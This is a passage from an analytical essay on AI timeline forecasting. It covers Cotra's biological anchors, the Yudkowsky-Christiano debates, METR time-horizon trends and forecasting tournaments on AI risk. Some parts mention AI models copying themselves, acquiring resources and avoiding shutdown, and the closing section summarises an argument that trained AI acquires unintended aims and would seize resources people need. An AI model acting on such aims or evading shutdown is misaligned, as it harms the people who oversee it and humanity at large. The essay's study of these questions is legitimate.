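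Training a network takes far more computation than running it. Cotra extrapolated from measurements of smaller networks to get a training estimate of 10^30 FLOP, then multiplied it by a factor that depended on how long the system must wait to learn whether it has done well. The factor was 1 for a wait of minutes, 1,000 for hours and 1,000,000 for years.

The middle case needs 10^33 FLOP. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost 10^16 dollars, more money than exists. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve about every 2.5 years, and better methods to halve the amount needed every two to three years. If both halve every 2.5 years, the cost of the training halves every 15 months and falls to about $150 billion by 2040. She also expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending to double every two years after that, reaching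 about $180 billion in 2040. By these figures, somebody could afford the training by then.

Cotra called her estimates of the computation needed biological anchors. She used six and gave each a weight.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A person's experience up to adulthood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
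| Brain-sized network, feedback within hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, feedback within years | 10^36 | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the computation done by animals during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The lowest estimate multiplies the brain's 10^15 FLOP a second by the 10^9 seconds of childhood and adolescence. It is probably too low, because training GPT-3 had already used almost that much computation. The highest estimate assumes that 10^20 animals, nearly all of them tiny worms, were alive at any time and that each did 10^5 FLOP a second for 10^16 seconds. Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the remaining 10% of her probability for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

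The mixture gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The median is later than 2040 partly because Cotra gave weight to anchors that require far more computation than the middle case. When Alexander replaced several of her weights and trends with his own, the median moved only to about 2065. This small shift is limited evidence that the forecast is reliable, because he was still using the same kind of model.

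### Three unknowns and one graph

In December 2021, Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a series of conversations between himself and forecasters, beginning with Moravec in 1988. Moravec estimated that the brain does 10^13 operations a second and that supercomputers would match it in 2010, when he expected human-level AI. Supercomputers got there in 2008, but human-level AI didn't arrive. In 2001 Kurzweil chose a figure of 2 × 10^16 and expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. Around 2006 someone online added up the computation done by evolution, got about 10^43 operations, and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky also included his own forecast of 2020, which he made as a teenager in 1999.

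He thought these forecasters had all made the same mistake. When AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of only the first. Knowing one of the three precisely doesn't help, just as a traveller who knows only their speed can't say when they will arrive.

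Yudkowsky compared computation to electricity. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply 20 watts to a computer, because chips and neurons obviously use energy differently. He argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems reasonable only because people don't know how either one turns it into thought.

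Karnofsky answered that he would take watts seriously if AI had reliably improved as it used more of them, and if its skills had begun to resemble an insect's when it used about as much power as an insect. He thought computation met these conditions. This is a good reply, because a forecaster can observe that systems improve with more computation without understanding why. But the improvement doesn't show that human-level ability lies at 10^33 FLOP, so the reply supports extending the trend much better than it supports that endpoint.

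Yudkowsky also tested the model on the past. If better methods only halve the computation needed every two or three years, 2006 methods should have been able to play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation that DeepMind's AlphaGo used a decade later. He found this absurd. Commenters replied that each method makes good use of extra computation only up to a point, and that new methods mainly raise that point.

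Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had helped Cotra with her report, gave the example of chess. With modern algorithms, a program could have won the 1995 computer championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But nobody could reach the standard of 2015 by running the 1995 algorithms on more computers. Hardware therefore looks more important than algorithms for reaching the old standard, but less important for reaching the new one. Cotra was asking about a standard that no program had reached, where her smooth rate of improvement is hardest to defend.

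### The failures as a reference class

Yudkowsky's list of failed forecasts is itself an outside view, in which the reference class is forecasts of AI based on biology and the success rate is zero. He has a character defend Cotra's report by saying that one more person making a mistake doesn't mean nobody can get it right, and he agrees. He wrote that past failures justify some doubt about a new argument but can't refute it. His case depends on the claim that Cotra repeated the earlier error, which is a claim about causes. This is consistent with his rule that an outside view works among causally similar cases, but it means that the title's claim that the trick never works adds little to his argument.

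The record is also thin because all the forecasts concern a single event, as did the failed dates in Armstrong and Sotala's database. Some forecasts haven't failed yet, including one that Yudkowsky himself mentions. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030.

Yudkowsky counted Moravec's forecast as a failure because its date had passed, but Karnofsky counted it as a success relative to what others expected at the time. In 1988 most people would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight. If it arrives between 2025 and 2040, which Karnofsky took to be roughly Yudkowsky's own expectation, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been much closer than the common opinion. Being in the same class as Moravec would then be to Cotra's credit.

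The essay also uses Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's joke that every forecast puts AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of about 2050. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, plotted old forecasts against this law, and his fitted line implied that a forecast made in 2020 should put AI more than thirty years away. When he left out forecasts later than 2100, a cut he admitted was arbitrary, the median forecast was 25 years ahead. Alexander concluded that expected dates had moved back by about a year per year since 1960, but not clearly since 1980. Even an exact law would only show that people choose thirty years out of habit, and a habitual forecast of thirty years will still be right if someone makes it thirty years before AI arrives.

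Yudkowsky then raised an objection to his own argument that he never fully answered. He had argued that Cotra's date was probably too late, because engineers would find methods that needed less computation than the ones she had considered. The same reasoning in 1988 would have wrongly implied that Moravec's date of 2010 was too late. Yudkowsky wrote that he gave this objection more than zero weight. In the end he separated his claim that the biological estimate is almost no evidence about the date, which his arguments support, from his intuition that the date was well before 2050.

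### Uncertainty does not always mean a later date

Yudkowsky is least patient in the essay when he writes about humility. A character called Humbali, who resembles the critic in *Hero Licensing*, calls Moravec's forecast of 2010 a base rate and tells Yudkowsky that the less sure he is, the closer he should move to it. In the conversation set around 2006, Humbali gives the same advice with the 10^43 figure as the new base rate. Yudkowsky replies that evolution producing a brain and engineers producing an AI are too different for one to supply a base rate for the other. Humbali is claiming the authority of Tetlock's forecasters for an analogy, which is the habit Kokotajlo had complained about six months earlier.

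Humbali also argues that greater uncertainty should always mean a later forecast, because Yudkowsky's earlier forecast concentrates its probability in fewer years and someone less sure would spread it more widely. Yudkowsky responds with the example of a forecaster whose median is 50,000 years away. That forecast is spread far more widely, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds arrogant. Yudkowsky's argument is correct and useful beyond this dispute, since a late date is also a claim that needs evidence.

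It doesn't justify everything Yudkowsky did with it. He said that reading the report had not changed his estimate at all, but someone can reject a method and still learn from the fact that careful people find it persuasive, as Lewis had argued in defending modesty.

### Karnofsky's upper bound

Karnofsky thought most of Yudkowsky's criticism was misplaced because it treated Cotra's report as pinpointing a date, while he read it as giving a rough upper limit. He reasoned that by the time somebody could afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, either that would work or somebody would have found a cheaper way. This argument does not require AI to come from the methods of 2020, and Cotra had discussed the possibility that it wouldn't. But she had also weighed this reasoning against possible causes of delay and decided to treat her dates as central estimates, so the report does more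 than set an upper limit.

Yudkowsky had also anticipated the argument about an upper limit, and replied that the limit holds only if the brute-force method works at all. He suspected that a network with exactly GPT-3's design would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4, not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender.

Karnofsky's side of the argument has held up better. The leading systems of 2026 are still large neural networks, and they are far more capable than GPT-4, so the paradigm Yudkowsky expected to run out has not done so. Companies did add other methods, including training on tasks with checkable answers and letting a model work on a problem for longer, so nobody has cleanly tested his claim about the exact design.

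### The error in Cotra's model

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Alexander looked back at the forecast. By then forecasters mostly expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to 2040 in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). Alexander used a report card by John Crox and measurements from Epoch AI to find out which input had gone wrong.

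Cotra's forecasts were close for spending and the price of computation, the trends with the best data, but she underestimated the gains from better methods. She had assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the measured figure was about 3. The computation available for training, adjusted for better methods, grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6.

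GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the middle anchor required ten billion times more. Developers would reach it in 18 years, in 2038, if training compute grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, or in ten years, in 2030, if it grew by a factor of 10.7. Crox also got 2030 when he put the new figures into Davidson's later version of the model.

The mistake was a poor choice of reference class. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She assumed an even slower rate because she expected a broad ability to improve more slowly than a narrow one. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on tasks at the frontier than on tasks that programs already do well. Cotra had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

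Alexander concluded that Cotra had been right to bet on smooth, measurable progress, and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. He also thought Yudkowsky had reasoned well about which way the forecast would be wrong. Yudkowsky had argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find faster ones first, so AI would come earlier either way.

The corrected model should not get too much credit. Its date of 2030 matches what forecasters expected in 2026, but nobody has yet built an AI that settles the matter, and the forecasters may all be wrong. Crox also had five more years of data to show which inputs needed correcting. Cotra's original 2020 forecast is a fairer test, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones forecasters now favour. Marius Hobbhahn, another researcher, had pointed out that she entered some of her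 most important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the forecast overconfident.

### Christiano's case for smooth progress

A few months before his essay on biology, Yudkowsky had argued with Christiano about whether AI's effects would arrive gradually. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published their conversations in November 2021. Christiano expected weaker AI to change the world substantially before any extremely powerful AI arrived. As a test, he proposed that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now.

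In a September discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano grouped AI with computers, aeroplanes, cars, solar panels and most other technologies. He said these began as crude prototypes that hardly mattered, and that by the time they had large effects, many firms were spending heavily on them and improvement had become steady. He said Yudkowsky was instead predicting something like nuclear weapons, and that even the Manhattan Project had taken years and enormous sums. He asked for other examples of technologies whose impact had jumped as Yudkowsky expected.

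Christiano also backed his outside view with a causal explanation of when progress should follow a smooth trend. When few people work on a problem, one clever team can leap ahead because nobody has tried the obvious things, but once thousands are working on it, they have usually taken the easy gains already.

In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people can always find something continuous if they look back for it. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it almost did. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. His main example was chimpanzees, which by his estimate have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, but have far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano had argued that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas companies will try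 to make every version of an AI useful. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason AI might develop differently, but doesn't show that it will develop smoothly.

Yudkowsky granted that some measures are smooth, such as world output, which adds up so many products that a leap in one barely changes the total. He expected output to stay on trend until an AI could act without going through the ordinary economy. Output has stayed close to its old path since 2021, as he predicted for the years before such an AI. But the four-year doubling that Christiano predicted could still come, so the record so far doesn't show which of them was right.

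### Chess and Go

Yudkowsky and Christiano looked at games because game-playing programs have ratings. Yudkowsky guessed that progress in chess had jumped with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then levelled off, then jumped again with DeepMind's programs. He said he had no strong opinion. Christiano gave him a list of the best programs' ratings by year, but said it ended too soon to show the full effect of neural networks.

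Go was the harder case for Christiano. Programs had gained about one stone, a step in playing strength, each year from 1980 to 2015. In 2012 they were strong amateurs. Four years later, the first version of AlphaGo was four or five stones better, roughly in line with the trend. Christiano therefore did not find it very surprising that a computer beat the best humans when it did.

Yudkowsky objected to measuring progress in stones, because someone might have chosen that unit afterwards to make the graph look smooth. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, and redid the calculation in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, stood about 3,200 points above the best system of 2012, or 16 years of progress at that rate in about five years. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that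 exaggerate gaps at the top, Christiano's best guess was that AlphaZero had arrived ten years ahead of the trend.

The trend predicted quite well when programs would beat the best human Go players, but it failed badly within two years. Programs had been moving through the range between good amateurs and champions, which looks wide to people but is small on the scale of what programs can do. Christiano attributed the leap to how little effort anyone had put into Go before DeepMind. That explanation fits the theory he held before the conversation. But it also means that forecasters must judge whether a field is crowded enough before they trust its trend line, and that judgment is an inside view.

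Yudkowsky and Christiano both struggled to say what would prove them wrong. Yudkowsky offered few near-term predictions that differed from Christiano's, apart from some odds on AI winning medals in mathematics. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he mentions one October result as slight evidence for Christiano's view. In November he said that EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames, would refute Christiano's view of modern AI if the report was true. Yudkowsky's own complaint about smooth graphs applies to that claim unless somebody had drawn the trend for learning speed beforehand.

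### A trend line tested in advance

The best test of trend extrapolation since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR plotted the horizons of leading models released since 2019 on a scale where each step is a doubling, fitted a straight line, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months.

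METR refitted the trend line in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) using a revised set of tasks. The time horizon doubled every 196 days across the whole series since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

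The next table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and shows where the original seven-month doubling would have led.

| Model | Date | Forecast from the first fit | Measured horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | (starting point) | 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.3 hours | about 12 hours |
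| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | 3.6 hours | at least 16 hours |

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, March 2026) corrected recent values down by up to 20%, much too little to make the forecast accurate. Within about a year, the first fit was too low by a factor of three or more. The fit since 2024 is too high, because a doubling every 89 days would have put February 2026 at about 17 hours. Later estimates fall between the two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

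Choosing the starting year is a reference class problem. The whole series has the most data, but it includes models built by older methods. The models since 2024 are more like the next model, but there are fewer of them, so a few unusual ones can change the slope. Alexander links the change of pace around 2024 to models that use more computation on each answer. Someone using Yudkowsky's weak inside view would have asked whether anything behind the trend was changing, which was the right question. But to use the answer, they would have needed to foresee that the change would speed up the trend, and by how much.

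METR's measure partly resolves Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight. He had written that by 2040 somebody would claim that everything since 2020 had happened on trend, and that nobody could say beforehand which trend they would pick. Nobody was plotting time horizons in 2021, and METR chose the measure in 2025 and worked backwards, so the good fit for 2019 to 2025 doesn't address his complaint. The later readings do, because METR had published the line before those models existed. Growth stayed roughly exponential but was faster than the line. This modestly supports Christiano's expectation of steady improvement, but it also shows that the seven-month doubling time was not a reliable rate. People who distrusted the line because they expected it to flatten made worse forecasts than those who extended it.

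METR's measure cannot yet show whether ability or its effects will jump near the human level, which is what Christiano and Yudkowsky most disagreed about. METR says its current tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours. If horizons have kept doubling every four months since Claude Opus 4.6, the best models of October 2026 can do tasks that take a person about 48 hours, three times the longest METR can measure reliably. A sudden jump beyond 16 hours would look the same on METR's graph as steady growth.

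## Forecasters who start from base rates, tested on AI since 2022

Yudkowsky and Christiano had few recorded forecasts to argue over. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock and his colleagues study prediction, began collecting them in large numbers. It asked people known for forecasting well from base rates and people who study AI the same questions about AI. Some questions could be answered within three years, and others not before 2100.

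### The persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests like the Good Judgment Project, nearly always on questions that resolved within two years. The others were experts on particular dangers, about 30 of them on AI.

The organisers wanted the two groups to persuade each other. Participants forecast, argued in teams and revised their numbers over four stages, and each team wrote up its main arguments. The organisers offered prizes for good explanations and for accuracy. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be checked in time to award prizes, so for dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say and earned more the closer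 they came.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives the median answers below. Catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Risk from AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
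| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Among the dangers they assessed, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war, measured in percentage points.

The superforecasters estimated a much higher risk of extinction than a simple base rate implies. Humans have survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 0.03% that they die out in the next one. The median superforecaster said 1% for extinction from all causes and 0.38% for extinction from AI, about five times their figure for nuclear war. Both groups also favoured more work on AI, giving it the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or the time of 100 new researchers.

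Estimates of very small probabilities like these can depend heavily on the format in which people answer. In a separate survey of the public, people who gave odds put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. One of the institute's staff expected superforecasters and experts to be less affected, but the tournament did not test that.

### Why so few people changed their minds

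In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander wrote that the design was meant to bring the experts and superforecasters to a shared answer, in the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would make this possible. They didn't reach one, and the institute reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

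Some participants blamed the format. In the comments on that announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the reasoning was no longer fresh in their mind. Another had wanted to set up calls because comment threads seemed too slow for such complicated disagreements. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn.

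The medians also depend on who stayed. According to another reader, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, versus 9% of the superforecasters. Experts willing to spend months arguing about the end of the world are probably more worried about it than their colleagues, so 3% is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

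Superforecasters are a select group too, which affects what reciprocal scoring can show. The people who best predicted everyone else's answers gave lower risks. The median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. These results don't establish that the lower estimates are better, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, and many of them had been discussing forecasts with each other for years. Both groups were about equally good at predicting the experts.

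Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less flattering explanation. Ideal reasoners would have changed their forecasts after four months of discussion, but people who look for evidence that confirms their view might not, especially when no result that could embarrass them is due soon. As evidence, the paper reports that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

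The overestimate looks like a bias. The other pattern is harder to interpret, because someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only after it passes some level of ability would also give ordinary forecasts for the near term and extreme ones for later years. Yudkowsky took that position on world output in his argument with Christiano.

### Eight more weeks of argument

Alexander suggested that many participants had never met the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months shared with a dozen other topics was too little time to consider them. The institute tested this in April and May 2023. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts concerned about it, whom staff at Open Philanthropy or others in effective altruism had recommended. Over eight weeks, the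 median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The 22 participants forecast the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates credited the attention AI had begun to get from governments and the public after GPT-4, not anything the sceptics had told them. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so unfamiliarity with them does not explain the gap. The organisers chose participants who disagreed, so the study can't be used to estimate how common either view is.

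The participants then looked for cruxes, questions due to be settled by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. The best one they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

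That is a small gain from the best available question. If METR did report such a model, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other side's. Sceptics also think such a report very unlikely, so they expect to learn little from the question. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and AI alignment researchers for the other side. Both sides were deferring to experts, but to different ones, a problem that Lewis's defence of modesty had left unresolved.

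### Do base rates explain the gap?

Both the sceptics and the concerned participants put the chance of AI outperforming people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100 at around 90%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force deciding the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years are much closer. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), written after an interview with Karger, leads with this result. Many of the sceptics also thought their own estimates for this century were worryingly high.

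Rosenberg and colleagues list the choice of reference class for unusual events among the deeper disagreements, though they did not try to measure how much of the gap it explains. The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes the sceptics as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, less intelligent ones often die out, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived.

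The sceptics and the concerned group agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humans would go extinct after lasting hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

The record of how other species have fared alongside humans does not settle much by itself. Humans wiped out mammoths, which were worth hunting and bred slowly, but raccoons are doing well. A team in the 2022 tournament argued on the sceptics' side that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea than people have to hunt down every raccoon. To decide which animal we would resemble, a forecaster has to answer causal questions about what an AI would want and whether people would be in its way.

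Much of the sceptics' case also rested on causal arguments. Teams argued that killing eight billion people is extremely hard, that two million live in the Sahara, and that armies would fight back. Teams did cite the record as well, noting that AI had missed earlier forecast dates and that Kurzweil's bold claims had not come true. Two forecasters wanted to give Yudkowsky little weight because of his past predictions. A reader of the tournament results thought the whole disagreement came down to whether to take the inside or the outside view of AI. I mostly agree, because the sceptics trusted records more, but they made causal arguments too.

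The two groups also differed over arguments with many steps. Three sceptics said their main disagreement with the other side was that many things would all have to go wrong before humanity died out, which they thought unlikely. Yudkowsky had attacked the same reasoning in *Hero Licensing*. Either side could be right, depending on whether the list describes one route to disaster or several. With invented figures, a single route that needs five independent steps, each 30% likely, has a chance of about 0.2%. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each give a combined chance of about 26%. Those totals are close to what the sceptics and the concerned group believed.

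### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Several concerned AI, including four about how it would do on well-known benchmarks. Three of the four asked about scores on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. The other asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

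| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more each time. The same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all four results, so they count as something closer to one surprise than four. Together they favour the experts by a factor of perhaps two to four, compared with about 65 if the results were independent.

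Superforecasters expected less change than experts did in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

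Individually, the members of neither group did better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. It probably beat the no-change rule but did not beat the trend rule.

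The result supports the outside view that extends existing trends over the one that assumes new technology usually disappoints. A forecaster who assumed disappointment would have done well on hydrogen and badly on AI, while one who extended each trend would have needed no opinion about either field. Extending a trend can still underestimate progress, as METR's first trend line for AI did. The result also comes from questions that had a trend to extend, and the tournament's larger questions do not have one.

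### The panels of 2026

The institute now also surveys a standing panel about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May on when artificial general intelligence would exist, defined as AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

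The condition makes the date sound earlier than it is. An expert with exactly those median views gives a 40% chance (half of 80%) that the system will exist by 2050, and puts the date for even odds some years later.

The superforecasters' date is now slightly earlier than the experts'. In 2022 they were much more doubtful than the experts, giving a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that general AI existed, while the experts gave 9%. The two surveys had different participants and definitions, so they don't measure how far anyone moved, but it is now hard to describe superforecasters as the people who expect AI late.

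Experts have been too cautious as well. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the institute judged that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This repeats the 2022 error, even though these experts had seen it. Benchmark results are weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive, because a system can reach the top score on a test and still fall short of the best professionals at the rest of their jobs.

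### From speed to catastrophe

The scores bear on how fast AI improves, and the tournament found no link between them and worry about catastrophe. People who forecast the first 38 questions well were as worried about 2100 as people who forecast them badly. Good forecasters also disagree about the danger. One reader of the tournament results noticed that several of the groups Alexander had singled out for accuracy gave higher AI risks than the typical superforecaster. One was Metaculus, a public forecasting site, which put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 1.9%.

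Learning how fast AI will develop doesn't settle the argument, as the forecasters' estimates show. In the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey gave a median 0.225% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. In the survey, they gave 1% on the assumption that general AI arrived by 2070. The AI experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Early AI would therefore raise the superforecasters' estimate more than fourfold, but it would also widen the gap between the groups from about 1.8 percentage points to 5. Rosenberg and colleagues similarly found in 2023 that learning whether AI had transformed economic growth by 2070 would be expected to leave a typical pair of forecasters further apart.

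Waiting until 2100 would not help much either. Suppose someone finds the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% equally credible. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance of no catastrophe and the concerned group gave 80%, so if none comes, this person should end the century about 56% confident in the sceptics. If a catastrophe does come, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. A publisher can check a forecasting method against hundreds of books, but this question will have only one result by 2100, and the more likely result would be weak evidence.

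So forecasters have to choose a reference class by argument. Two works from 2025 make the opposing cases about as well as anyone has.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, as opposed to a new species. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to determine the speed of change. Their best-known precedent is the electric factory. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and work around many small motors.

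They expect the same delay to give people time to deal with the dangers. Companies don't trust a system with important decisions until it has proved itself on lesser ones, so an AI that badly misread its instructions would fail long before it had any power. They treat accidents and misuse as problems for regulation, security and ordinary engineering, and want policy that makes society better at absorbing shocks.

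The sceptics in the 2023 study had made a similar point, that people keep underestimating how long old technology persists. The comparison is also one of the better kinds of outside view, because it rests on several well-documented cases with a common cause, which is that organisations are slow to change. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that extinction by AI has no reference class at all and that governments should not act on anyone's percentage. They use their 2025 precedents only to judge how fast adoption goes, a question that does have past cases.

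The best reply is that people operated the technology in all those cases, including the electric motors, and the delay came from people having to learn, reorganise and agree. An AI that could do the reorganising would remove some of the cause of the delay. Yudkowsky made the same objection earlier to Kurzweil's trend line, which human engineers had helped produce. AI would also not need to spread through the whole economy to be dangerous, since a handful of companies build the most capable systems and use them first in their own research.

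Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted part of this. Later in 2025 they wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Alexander and others from the opposing side. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it can match people across the board, and that a system with that ability would not be one if it were built and deployed soon. The comparison with electricity therefore depends on the judgment that such a system is far away or will spread slowly, and the history of electric factories can't establish that.

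### An argument from mechanism

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They claim that if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI better than humanity at nearly every mental task, everyone will die, but they don't say when.

Their argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers set up a process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well in training, rather than writing its behaviour themselves, and nobody can tell from those numbers what aims it has acquired. Their precedent is evolution, which shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. They argue that a trained AI would likewise end up with aims that only loosely resemble what it was trained for. If it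 were far more capable than people, it would pursue those aims with the resources people need to live. Engineers could not correct the mistake by trial and error, because every test would be on a system still too weak to defeat people.

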